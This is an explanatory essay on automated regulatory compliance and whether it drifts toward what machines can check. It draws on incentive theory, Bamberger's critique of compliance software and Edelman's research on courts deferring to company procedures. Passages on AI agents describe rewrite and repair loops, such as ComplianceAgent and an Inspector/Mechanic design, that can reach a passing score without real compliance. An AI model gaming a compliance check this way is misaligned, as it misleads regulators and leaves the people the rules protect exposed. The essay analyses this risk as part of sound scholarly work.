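# When AI systems enforce rules, does compliance drift toward what machines can check?

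## How a rule becomes a machine check

Automated compliance checking uses software to test whether an organization meets its legal duties. Banks use it to look for money laundering in transactions, companies to look for security gaps in their computer systems, and government agencies to check applications for benefits. Vendors call their products regtech, short for regulatory technology. Programmers used to write all the tests by hand, but firms have begun to give some of the work to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) use the term "automated compliance" for the stage at which AI systems perform many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own, and they expect it to make regulation less costly.

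Legal scholars have worried about these tools since well before AI agents existed. They fear that an organization will start to treat passing the test as compliance, and that regulators and courts will come to accept the same test.

### One requirement, one check

In an invented example, a regulation requires that access to customer data be "appropriate". A lender has 2,000 staff accounts that can open its customer database, and it buys software to show that it complies. Appropriateness is hard to compute, so the vendor designed the software to check whether each account has a dated record of a manager reviewing its access. If all 2,000 accounts have one, the dashboard turns green.

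The word "appropriate" makes this regulation a *standard*, which leaves the decision to judgment, like a duty to drive with reasonable care. A *rule*, in the narrow legal sense, fixes the answer in advance, like a 65 mph limit. (Outside this contrast, "rule" means any legal requirement.) Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterward, when applying it to what people did.

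The regulation's *purpose* is to keep customers' details away from people with no business reason to see them. The review record is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the purpose. It is a sensible proxy, since a manager who looks carefully will notice the employee who changed departments in March. The software's test is a *machine check*, meaning that software or an AI system runs and scores it, and no person judges the individual case. A human auditor could count review records too, but she might also look at a few of the accounts.

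### Translation, substitution, adoption

The claim that compliance drifts toward what machines can check is really several claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

*Translation* is the loss of meaning when someone turns a rule into a machine check. Researchers could test for it at the lender by asking privacy lawyers to judge a few hundred accounts by the word "appropriate", without showing them the software's results. If the lawyers find that many accounts with a valid record belong to people who don't need the data, the check has lost some of the rule's meaning. If the lawyers and the software agree on nearly all the accounts, including the awkward cases, the check has lost nothing that matters.

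The comparison needs a baseline, because lawyers also disagree with each other. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which legally trained people turned the Australian Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they first agreed on key terms. A mismatch between a check and one lawyer's reading therefore proves little unless it is larger than the usual disagreement among lawyers. Another option is to compare the code with independent records instead of legal opinion, as the paper does for Korean provisions on which companies count as small or medium-sized.

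*Substitution* means that people shift effort from serving the rule's purpose to passing the check. Its sign is a pass rate that rises while the outcome stays the same or gets worse. Suppose that in the year after the lender installs the software, the share of accounts with a current review record rises from 70% to 99%, but the share with needless access stays at 12%. That would support substitution, though a fall in needless access from 12% to 4% would count against it.

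This test is easy to get wrong. The outcome figure has to come from outside the check, for instance from a hand audit, or the test is circular. A flat outcome might also mean that reviews never did much good, in which case effort didn't shift. Evidence about effort helps here, such as the fact that managers who used to spend five minutes on an account now approve fifty names with one click. Without similar firms for comparison, nobody can tell whether needless access was rising everywhere, which would make a flat outcome at this lender a success.

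*Adoption* happens when a regulator, court or standard-setter accepts passing the check as compliance. The evidence for it is an official act, such as an examiner closing a lender's file after seeing a dashboard that shows a pass, or a judge dismissing a customer's suit because the records were complete. Evidence against it would be an examiner seeing the same dashboard, reviewing forty accounts anyway and fining the lender for what she finds.

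Much practice probably falls in between. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding firms that properly use an approved AI compliance tool. Regulators might inspect them less often, or presume them compliant unless someone shows otherwise. A statute might also treat use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. Lawyers call a provision that protects firms on stated conditions a *safe harbor*. Of these rewards, only conclusive evidence would close the question of whether access was appropriate, at least in a negligence suit. Adoption may also not require a statute, if the sociologist Lauren Edelman is right that law takes part of its meaning from the practices of the organizations it regulates, a theory she called legal endogeneity.

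A poor translation can be harmless on its own, if the lender's managers keep reviewing access carefully and the record is just a by-product. Adoption can be harmless too. When a law requires firms to file a form by March 31, a timestamp shows whether a firm met the deadline, so a regulator loses nothing by relying on it. Full drift occurs only when the check misses part of the rule, people direct their effort toward the check, and an authority accepts the result.

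### What resembles drift

Fraud can produce the same green dashboard, for example if an administrator at the lender runs a script that stamps 2,000 review records overnight. Those records are false, and somebody knows it. Drift can happen without false records, because the manager did open the list and press "approve" on the date shown. Safeguards against deceit may therefore miss it. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny their safe harbor to firms that give the tool incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulate it, and a lender whose managers approve fifty names with one click has arguably done neither. They also want regulators to be confident that the tool, properly used, achieves the desired safety results in practice. That condition would catch drift, but it is much harder to verify.

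A check can also be partial without misleading anyone. The lender might use its software only to find the sixty accounts that nobody has reviewed, and let a privacy officer judge appropriateness. The code and the proxy are the same as before, but this is honest simplification because nobody treats a pass as an answer to the legal question. An outsider could tell whether the lender treats it that way by watching what it does about an account that passes but looks wrong.

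Lawmakers sometimes replace a standard with a rule on purpose. Kaplow explains that they might do so because standards, though usually easier to write than rules, are harder for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply, and because people are more likely to follow a command when they can easily find out what it requires. If a legislature replaced "appropriate" with "reviewed by a manager every 90 days", some needless access would become lawful and some harmless access unlawful. But the legislature has the authority to accept that loss, and it would be doing so in public.

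When firms use compliance software, the vendor often decides how to interpret a rule. Law professor Kenneth Bamberger made this argument about financial firms in *Technologies of Compliance*, which Caroline Bradley reviewed for Jotwell in 2009. According to her review, programmers effectively choose how to read the law, and their code turns principles into rules even where regulators had deliberately preferred principles. Bamberger objected that private parties were making these choices where regulators could not see them.

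The distinction between deliberate choice and drift is less clear when lawmakers pick a rule because machines can check it. O'Keefe and Frazier list developing and advocating AI policies that are easier to automate as one way to speed up automated compliance. A legislature that followed this advice would be making a deliberate choice, but the limits of software would have shaped it.

### Coded checks and AI agents

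*Technological Due Process*, by the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008), describes older software of the same kind as the lender's, used in government agencies. Programmers translate policy into a set of decision tables, called a "rules base", and a "rules engine" applies the tables to the facts of each case. Meaning gets lost in the translation because programming languages have smaller vocabularies than human ones, programmers often know little about the policy, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than the weighing of several factors.

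In her example, US food stamp law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer may be tempted to code the three months and leave out the rest. A menu can also leave out part of a rule. In 2005 Florida's online application for public assistance had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, so those relatives could not apply, contrary to state law. These systems decided people's claims and the lender is checking its own compliance, but the coding step is the same.

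*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who say that only prescriptive rules are easy to code, and that a provision requiring judgment needs a human decision-maker. The lender's vendor avoided the need for one by replacing the judgment with a date. One database query contains the vendor's whole interpretation of "appropriate", which it settled before anyone looked at an account.

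AI agents loosen the constraint. They run on large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and write it. Greg Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (2026), a note for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes agents as pursuing goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". For compliance checking, *CTRAG* (2026) says that language models, unlike rule-based systems, can interpret a requirement and reason over an organization's own documents. It adds that invented facts and weak links between findings and evidence still limit their use where the stakes are high. At the lender, an agent could read the regulation and its official guidance, then pull job titles, transfers and access logs. It could find and report that someone who moved from collections to marketing in March still opens loan files, even though the dated-record query would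 have passed that account.

So agents ought to reduce the loss in translation, at least for standards. How much depends on what the agent reads and what evidence it receives. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes in unusual detail a prototype, ComplianceAgent, that reads very little of the law it applies. It tests French texts against thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal instruments. A language model scores each text from 0 to 1, with no hand-written scoring logic, and a score of 0.80 or below counts as a failure. The instruments are stored as 847 passages, but every scoring call receives the same summary of just three of them, the ones closest to a generic query about "key points", rather than the provisions relevant to the text.

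The agent still sorted all fifteen test texts correctly. The texts were blunt. In one, an invented state announces an embargo on all medicine exports, including essential medicines for civilians. Every score was either at most 0.05 or at least 0.88, so the test gives no evidence about partly conforming or ambiguous texts, as Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault point out. Most texts judged against a word like "appropriate" are partly conforming or ambiguous.

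When a text fails ComplianceAgent's check, the same model that scored it uses the explanation of why it failed to write a new version, then scores that version. It can make up to three rewrites before the case goes to a human reviewer. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault evaluated only the scoring and left for later whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original. If the text were the lender's data-access policy, the loop could turn a failing policy into a passing one without changing any employee's access.

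Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose a similar loop that repairs more than wording. An "Inspector" diagnoses whether an AI system complies with the law, a "Mechanic" alters the system's data, models or documents, and the Inspector tests again until it finds compliance. The Mechanic might filter a dataset or retrain a model, so the system's conduct can change. Marino and Lane regard false findings of compliance as especially harmful because they stop the Mechanic from making a repair that the law requires. The stopping rule adds another risk, because a Mechanic that keeps trying until the Inspector passes the system will sometimes find a change that passes the test without making the system comply with the law. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) argues more generally that a policy becomes a proxy target when the model that must comply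 with it also interprets what compliance means.

An agent's reading of a rule is also harder to inspect than a query, and it can vary between runs. Anyone who can read code can see that the lender's software looks only for a date. ComplianceAgent scored one conforming text five times and returned 0.95 three times and 0.88 twice. That spread is small, but a coded check would have returned the same score every time. An agent may also produce the coded check itself, since a firm that asks one to turn a regulation into internal procedure may well get back the dated-record query.

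### The work agents do now

*LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists agents for anti-money-laundering investigations, due diligence on drug assets, checks on transfers of personal data, and content moderation. Many of these are research systems, though companies also sell agents that track new regulations and check documents against them. O'Keefe and Frazier expect advanced agents to also file transparency reports, train employees and correspond with regulators, and they cite firms that already use AI for some of this work.

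FINRA's staff asked brokerage firms what they were doing, and Ruppert reports that firms are moving from discussion into "early practical deployment". They are beginning to explore agents that watch trading for manipulation and insider dealing, handle money-laundering alerts and run routine fraud checks, with varying degrees of human oversight. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) describes a more modest use of chatbots in audit and compliance teams, where chatbots produce rough drafts and people still reconstruct the evidence and verify each clause. Regulators are considering agents for their own work too. The head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in June 2026 that the agency was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep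 Up*.

Most of these tasks, apart from surveillance and fraud detection, fall under what *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) calls the compliance burden: interpreting rules, assessing risks, writing reports and making disclosures. The term excludes the change in conduct that a law demands, such as a police department dismantling a facial recognition system after a ban. Ohm expects some paperwork to be hard to automate, including duties that require people to deal with one another, such as scrutiny by a board or consultation with the public. A machine check on such a duty can confirm that minutes of the meeting exist, and perhaps that they mention the right topics.

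## What theory predicts about effort, cost and legal meaning

A board that expects a machine to look for its minutes has a reason to keep good minutes, but no new reason to hold a good discussion. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. Their model predicts that effort will shift toward the measured duties, and it also shows when the shift should be small. Because the model takes the measure as given, Bamberger's argument about compliance software is a better guide to how rules are translated into something a machine can check. Ohm, and O'Keefe and Frazier, are more hopeful because they expect AI to make compliance cheap.

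### Why effort follows the score

Holmstrom and Milgrom open with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Standard models of incentives couldn't represent the opponents' worry because they covered only how hard a worker would work at a single task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks, so pay also affects how he divides his time and attention among them.

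Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only one. If the measure is accurate, the best bonus rate for the measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

and noise in the measure shrinks it. B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the extra strain that work on one task adds to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive, and the bonus should be smaller than the measured work alone would justify. It can even be negative. When one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

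This applies to regulation if the regulator takes the employer's place, the firm takes the worker's, and avoided penalties replace pay. The lender's access reviews could then either help or hinder the work that isn't checked. If a manager has to open each account to sign the review, he also sees job titles and transfers, which helps with the unchecked work. If he can approve fifty names with one click, the review only takes time away from looking at the accounts.

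In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result, a homeowner hires a contractor and can verify the finishing date but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to her. The contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides them. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time. The best contract of the kind they study therefore pays only a flat fee, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. The result is this extreme because he has no preference between the two tasks, and a contractor who takes pride in careful work would respond less to the bonus.

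### Ten hours of compliance work

A simpler example gives a sense of the sizes involved. A firm has 10 hours a week for protecting customer data. It spends *a* hours on work that a machine checks, such as access reviews, and *b* hours on work that nothing checks, such as finding out whether people who changed departments still need the data. Suppose that the harm prevented, in arbitrary units, is

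2√a + 2√b

The square roots give both kinds of work diminishing returns, so the first hour on either prevents more harm than the tenth. The firm's score on the checked work is 2√a.

| What the firm is scored on | Checked hours | Unchecked hours | Score on checked work | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, and it splits its time evenly | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| Checked work only | 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
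| Checked work, plus the other work at half weight | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 8.49 |

When only the checked work counts, the firm spends all ten hours on it. Its score rises by 41% while the harm it prevents falls by 29%. Although nobody has lied, anyone who sees only the dashboard will conclude that data protection has improved.

The last row adds a weaker check on the neglected work, which counts half as much. The firm now shifts hours to that work until another minute earns the same on either side, when *a* is four times *b*. The two hours it spends on the neglected work recover more than four fifths of the loss. A check with quarter weight attracts only 35 minutes but still recovers about half. So partial checking distorts effort, but a regulator can repair most of the damage without checking everything equally strongly.

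That conclusion depends on the square roots, which make the first minutes spent on a neglected duty valuable. This doesn't hold for some duties, such as an investigation that produces no findings until its third day and so gains little from 35 minutes a week.

It also assumes that the weak check measures the neglected duty. Suppose the firm can satisfy the check by writing stock justifications, and spends its two hours on those. The harm prevented is then 5.66, less than the 6.32 with no second check, because the two hours came out of useful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for manipulation, and find that choosing the best incentive means weighing the resources wasted on it against the real work the incentive produces. They cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

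In the same example, weaker incentives can prevent more harm than strong ones. Without a score, the firm might do less compliance work, but five hours split evenly between checked and unchecked work prevent as much harm as ten hours of checked work alone. Dropping the score therefore prevents more harm if the firm would still put in more than five hours for its own reasons.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, and this is the weakest point in extending their model from employees to regulated firms. The assumption is plausible for teachers, and a bank that fears losing its customers may also protect their data unprompted. A firm that profits from the violation won't, and it may make no effort at all if nothing is scored, so even a check that covers its duties very unevenly is better than none.

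Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with patterns in how companies pay and employ people. Factories that pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully, which amounts to adding the second check. Electronics companies tend to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, when individual sales are hard to measure. This evidence concerns employment and sales contracts, so applying the model to regulators is an extrapolation.

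They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure ones to another, which doesn't require better measurement. The lender could have one employee, or an AI agent, keep the review records, while a privacy officer who isn't scored on records spends her week on awkward cases. She would then have no reason to take time from those cases to improve the dashboard scores, but somebody could still cut her budget to improve them.

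### Assumptions inside the software

In 2010, in the aftermath of the financial crisis, Bamberger asked who decides what banks' automated systems measure when they are used to manage risks as regulators require. According to Caroline Bradley's review for Jotwell, he described the law changing when managers decide how the firm will apply it, and again when it is built into programs, perhaps in ways the managers don't fully understand. The groups of experts who produce such a system communicate imperfectly, so one group may treat another's assumption as a settled fact.

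Bamberger concluded that systems meant to control risk had become a source of it. *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* (Morse, 2019) cites Bamberger's article for the example of private automated systems that failed to recognize risks to bank capital before the crisis. The episode shows that such systems can fail badly, but it's unclear how much of the failure came from translating law into code, because banks and regulators were also relying too heavily on the mathematical models behind the software.

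Morse's own example shows the mechanism more clearly. Timekeeping software for hourly workers subtracts scheduled breaks from recorded hours. Suppose employees routinely work through those breaks, as their supervisors expect, and the law entitles them to pay for the time. The software turns the programmer's assumption that people take their breaks into a legal conclusion that the employer owes them nothing for that time, yet the records look complete and correct. With two fifteen-minute breaks a day, 200 working days and a wage of $10 an hour, each worker loses $1,000 a year, and ten million workers lose $10 billion. The figures are hypothetical, but vendors do translate the law into software once and sell it many times, so one mistake reaches every customer.

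The same concentration could make mistakes easier to correct. Morse imagines, without recommending it, that the government holds the software's maker liable for the errors of all its users. Makers would then fix the software or charge more to cover the risk. She worries that the law might drift toward the government's preferred reading, and that individuals would lose control of their own claims. Still, her idea weakens one part of Bamberger's complaint, because a regulator who examines the vendor can see an interpretation that individual employers can't.

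Other researchers have found the translation problem outside banking. The Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) presents work by Ben Green and colleagues, who concluded that the divide between computer science and law makes legal software "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions". More careful programming would presumably remove some of these problems.

Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that the openness of legal language is useful. Lawmakers can't fix in advance how people will understand a rule in every future case, and they know this, so they leave room for people to interpret it, and to object, when it is applied. Software that runs on a fixed reading acts before anyone has argued over what the rule means, and better programming wouldn't solve this. His example is a benefits calculator whose answer people treat as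 legally accurate when it isn't. Even the questions in a program will shape what a citizen thinks the law is about. Still, Diver accepts that legal texts are often obscure and expensive to get help with, and he thinks some ways of coding rules could strengthen legal protection.

If Edelman is right that law absorbs the practices of the organizations it regulates, a vendor's hidden assumption could eventually become the accepted meaning of the legal duty. To catch such assumptions earlier, Bamberger wanted more transparency, regulators with enough technical skill to examine the systems, continuing collaboration between regulators and firms, and a recognized place for human judgment. Mulligan and Bamberger (2026) extend this approach to AI in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, arguing that decisions to regulate through technology should rest on public values, the expertise of agencies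 in each field and public participation.

Bamberger was writing about ordinary code. An AI agent that reads the regulation directly doesn't depend on one programmer's version of it, but somebody still chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which records it would receive. Those choices can carry assumptions, just as a database query does.

### The case for cheap compliance

The optimistic case starts with the cost of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that an average US firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks, and that compliance with financial crime rules costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. They say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that as AI improves, any given level of safety assurance will cost less. They propose that some AI rules take effect only once tools can automate compliance with them.

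Ohm goes further and expects the cost of compliance to fall close to zero. He reasons that most compliance work is among the simpler kinds of legal work. In randomized experiments, law students using AI tools finished typical legal tasks faster and did most of them better, so he expects compliance tasks to be even easier to delegate to AI. He tests the idea on the European Union's AI Act, which is as long as a novel and which critics call crippling. Under the act, companies must record dozens of kinds of information about high-risk systems, from their intended purpose to the suitability of their training data. Ohm reviews these duties and finds that AI could at least partly automate all of them. He expects cheap specialist consultancies to follow, which would let startups afford the compliance work that now favors large companies.

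A cheaper machine check could still be a bad one, so the optimists' better argument is about machines' ability to read meaning. Ohm gives an example from Germany. LAION, a nonprofit, had compiled a list of links to billions of images for use in AI training. German copyright law permits copying for text and data mining, but outside scientific research a copyright owner can opt out in a "machine readable" way. Much of the expert commentary had focused on robots.txt, a fixed-format file that indicates which automated visitors a website admits. The owners who sued LAION had written their objection in ordinary sentences in their terms of service. A Hamburg trial court took the view that this could be enough, because state-of-the-art technology can read such sentences.

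On that view, the owners didn't need to translate their wishes into code, because the machine could work from the original wording. If the same holds for regulation, the lender's vendor has no excuse for replacing "appropriate" with a date. A ban on scraping is easier to recognize than inappropriate access, though, so the case shows that this approach is possible but leaves open how widely it applies.

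O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a comparison of how people and language models judge whether someone acted reasonably. Legal scholars generally think that a precaution's cost and effectiveness should matter most, but human jurors give more weight to how common the precaution is, and the language models did too. Other studies found cases where models and people judge differently, sometimes depending on the model. A checker that shares jurors' habits could apply a standard roughly as a jury would, including the emphasis on common practice that scholars generally consider mistaken.

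In the ten-hour example, work went unchecked because no query could capture it and human auditors had time for only a few accounts. An AI agent could read the job history behind all 2,000 accounts. Its judgments might be rough, but a rough check at half weight raised the harm prevented from 6.32 to 8.49. On this argument, AI agents would shrink the gap in measurement that causes substitution, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would be a reason to use more of them.

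### Limits the optimists concede

Ohm's definition of compliance burden leaves out changes in conduct, so the burden could fall to zero while the cost of obeying the law stayed the same. O'Keefe and Frazier use a broader definition that includes substantive costs, such as reengineering a product to meet a standard, and they expect more cost to remain than Ohm does.

The difference matters for drift. Suppose that documenting a safe product and making one each costs $1 million today, and AI cuts the cost of documentation to $10,000. A firm that must do both saves almost half. A firm that can get away with documentation alone still saves $1 million by not making the product safe, but the documents that hide this now cost it $10,000 instead of $1 million.

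Some tasks can't be automated. O'Keefe and Frazier mention guarding a data center, testing that depends on human ingenuity, and waiting periods, since software can't shorten a rule that forbids releasing a model for six months. They also point out that a forecast of cheap compliance is little help to a firm that has to comply before the tools exist. Ohm concedes that vague or badly drafted rules will be hard to automate, which is awkward because AI's reading ability is supposed to be most useful for open-ended standards. He also fears that if machines can handle any amount of complexity, lawmakers will lose a reason for restraint and may write rules that no person can follow, creating many opportunities for arbitrage and fraud.

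Automating compliance also makes it easier to game. O'Keefe and Frazier want compliance tools to resist manipulation, and they warn that an automated test for whether a model can help engineer pathogens might also serve as a training signal for someone who wants to build such a model. Similarly, a firm could put its access policy through a rewriting loop like ComplianceAgent's as often as it liked, which gives it far more attempts than a human auditor's yearly visit would.

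### When a machine enforces every rule

Machine checks might also hold firms to the law too strictly, a possibility that participants discussed at the 2025 workshop. More than forty scholars met there, in Cambridge, to consider law-following AI, meaning agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. In their account of the discussions, which doesn't claim a consensus, O'Keefe and colleagues compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Comprehensive automated monitoring of Europe's data protection law could likewise lead to strict enforcement of provisions that authorities rarely enforce, including some that legislators never meant anyone to apply so aggressively.

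The objection is that lawmakers may have relied on the difference between written law and enforced law. A driver doing 67 in a 65 mph zone has broken the rule, but few legislators expected the police to stop her. An agent that enforces the text exactly therefore changes the law in practice. Part of the rule is also lost in translation, because leniency was part of how it worked. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that, for many laws, agents probably should not be held to perfect obedience.

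Stricter enforcement can also make substitution worse. Suppose the firm with a half-weight check on its neglected work now faces an agent that catches every late access review, which doubles the stakes on checked work. The check on neglected work then carries only a quarter of the weight of those stakes, down from half. The firm cuts its neglected work from two hours to 35 minutes to make sure that no review is late, and it prevents less harm to customers (7.67, down from 8.49).

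A designer could try to build the slack back in. The workshop described this as a choice between a textualist agent, which follows the words of the law, and a purposivist agent, which follows its aims. If a manager completes a 90-day review on day 91 because she was in the hospital, the textualist agent reports a violation, while the purposivist agent checks whether the delay exposed anyone's data. The purposivist approach sounds more sensible, but somebody has to tell the agent what the rule is for and how late a review can be without defeating that purpose. Where a law divides benefits between consumers and companies, the agent also needs a way to resolve the trade-off. If the vendor supplies these answers, it takes over the interpretive choices that Bamberger wanted to keep in public view, and it makes more of them than a programmer who codes a fixed deadline.

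Legislators could build the leniency into the law themselves, for instance by allowing ten extra days for every review. This works for deadlines and speed limits, where people know roughly how much tolerance they want. It is harder for a standard, because nobody can list in advance every excuse a sensible official would accept.

### Conditions for each prediction

When AI reduces the time needed to comply, the harm prevented can rise or fall depending on what firms do with the time they save. Suppose the firm with ten hours needs a score of only 4.47 on its checked work to pass, which used to take five hours. An AI agent makes that work ten times as productive, so half an hour is now enough. If the firm spends the other nine and a half hours on the unchecked work, the harm prevented rises from 8.94 to 10.64. If it cuts those hours instead, the figure falls to 4.47. In both cases, the labor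 needed to pass drops by 90%, as the optimists predict, and the dashboard shows the same pass.

For the better outcome, the firm needs a reason to spend the saved hours on the neglected work. That reason might be its own interest in preventing harm, or an agent's check that covers this work and that the firm can't satisfy with text alone. Easier compliance helps most when the checked work is a large part of preventing harm, such as patching known security flaws, where a machine can confirm that the flaw is gone.

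Holmstrom and Milgrom's distortion should be worst where checked and unchecked duties compete for the same people's time, a failed check is expensive, and the firm has little reason of its own to do the unchecked duties well. It should be mild where passing the check requires doing the useful work anyway. A regulator who knows which of these conditions hold in an industry can use the model to predict the direction of the effect, but not its size without data on how much harm an hour spent on each duty prevents.

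Bamberger's prediction applies only to rules that leave something to interpret, which a filing deadline hardly does. It also depends on the interpretation staying hidden. It would be much weaker if vendors had to show regulators how their systems interpret each duty, and if an employee or customer could get a person to reconsider the result. AI agents that interpret standards well would weaken the claim that software turns principles into rules, but they wouldn't answer his question about who chose the interpretation. The objection to perfect enforcement is strongest for laws that depend on an unwritten tolerance of some violations, and weak for laws where even one violation is serious, such as a ban on selling customers' data to criminals.

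## How American courts came to accept company procedures as compliance

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and Bamberger's argument are about firms and their vendors, and neither explains why a court would accept what the firms produce. Lauren Edelman tried to explain this with her theory of legal endogeneity, which she and her colleagues tested on more than three decades of American employment discrimination cases. Those cases involved no compliance software. The courts accepted company procedures, such as systems for handling employees' grievances.

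"Endogenous" describes something that arises inside the system it acts on, as law does if companies' own practices shape what judges think it requires.

### From a vague law to a legal defense

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Neither Title VII nor the later federal equal employment statutes require employers to adopt any particular policy or create any particular office. The ban is a standard, and employers have trouble showing that they have met it, because whether a manager passed someone over for her race depends on his motives.

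Employers therefore had to invent ways to look law-abiding. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how companies set up equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and wrote formal rules for evaluating and disciplining staff. Sociologists call these structures symbolic because they signal attention to the law. *Symbolic compliance* covers both a complaint procedure that gets a wronged employee her job back and one that never helps anyone, since both send the same signal.

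Personnel managers and employment lawyers spread the structures from company to company. They had an interest in doing so, because people who can manage a law become more valuable when it sounds threatening and uncertain. Inside companies, managers recast legal problems as management problems. They might treat racism or sexism as a personality conflict or a failure of communication. A manager who handles a complaint this way may settle the quarrel without anyone asking whether the company broke the law. Affirmative action became "diversity management", which could count variety in dress alongside variety in race.

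After telling employers that company procedures would protect them, lawyers argued to judges that the procedures should do so. Some employees' lawyers may also have come to believe this and discouraged clients who hadn't used the company's procedure from suing. Judges were receptive, since most federal judges had held leadership positions in organizations and had represented large ones as lawyers. They began to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence of the employer's good faith.

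In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers' harassment procedures a formal role in legal defenses, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer could now defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. A judge assessing reasonable care can examine whether a procedure works, but a judge in a hurry can check only whether one exists. Each time an employer wins with this defense, other employers have more reason to adopt the same procedure.

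### What the opinions show

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They searched the legal database Westlaw for every decision under the main employment discrimination statutes, including unpublished ones, and found 34,578 opinions from district courts, which hold trials, and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They put each group in date order and took every fiftieth opinion, or the next one that decided a discrimination claim on its merits if that one didn't. They left out the Supreme Court because its few cases change the outcome of later ones.

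Law students with at least 100 hours of training read the opinions and coded how each judge treated 45 types of structure, from antidiscrimination policies to layoff plans. The coding had three levels of acceptance. A judge makes a *reference* to a grievance procedure by only mentioning that the company has one. The procedure has *relevance* if the judge indicates that it bears on whether discrimination occurred. *Deference* means that the judge infers from the procedure that the company acted lawfully, without examining whether the procedure is adequate or despite strong evidence that it isn't.

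Krieger and colleagues describe an example of the last category, *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984). A personnel director had told a dismissed employee that filing a grievance would be "useless". The appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination, partly because the employee hadn't filed a grievance. It also accepted that the hospital had dismissed him in a reduction in force, although he was the only person to lose his job.

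Some judges discussed a procedure's quality without really assessing it. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the company had used formal ratings to decide whom to lay off. The court called the system adequate and dismissed as irrelevant that the company had gone back and changed the ratings, and that it had ranked the plaintiff much too low on one criterion.

*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), decided just after the sample ends, is a starker example. The employer's harassment policy required employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who was the man the plaintiff accused, and gave no assurance against retaliation. Both defects went against the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws. The court acknowledged the defects but ruled for the employer, writing that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do."

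A ruling for the employer counts as deference only if the judge didn't look at how the procedure worked. One teacher lost an age discrimination suit in 1997 after the court checked that his school district had followed each step of its discipline policy, from warnings to a last-chance notice. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said its anti-nepotism policy prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband also worked there. The judge read the policy and ruled for her, finding that her promotion wouldn't have violated it and that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives were employees.

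Both relevance and deference became more common over time. In the district courts, judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. The rise in the circuit courts was probably less steep than it looks. The average opinion in the sample dates from 1990, so the zero is based on rather few early appeals, and the published curves are seven-year averages.

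Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the legal claim required the judge to rule on something that nobody could observe directly. The clearest example is *disparate treatment*, which means intentional discrimination. Judges have to infer the intent from circumstances, and a formal procedure looks like a sign of a rational employer. Judges deferred more often in these cases than in hostile work environment cases, even though harassment is where the Supreme Court had made company procedures part of the legal test. The Court did so in June 1998, so only the last eighteen months of the sample could reflect the change.

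### Who won when judges deferred

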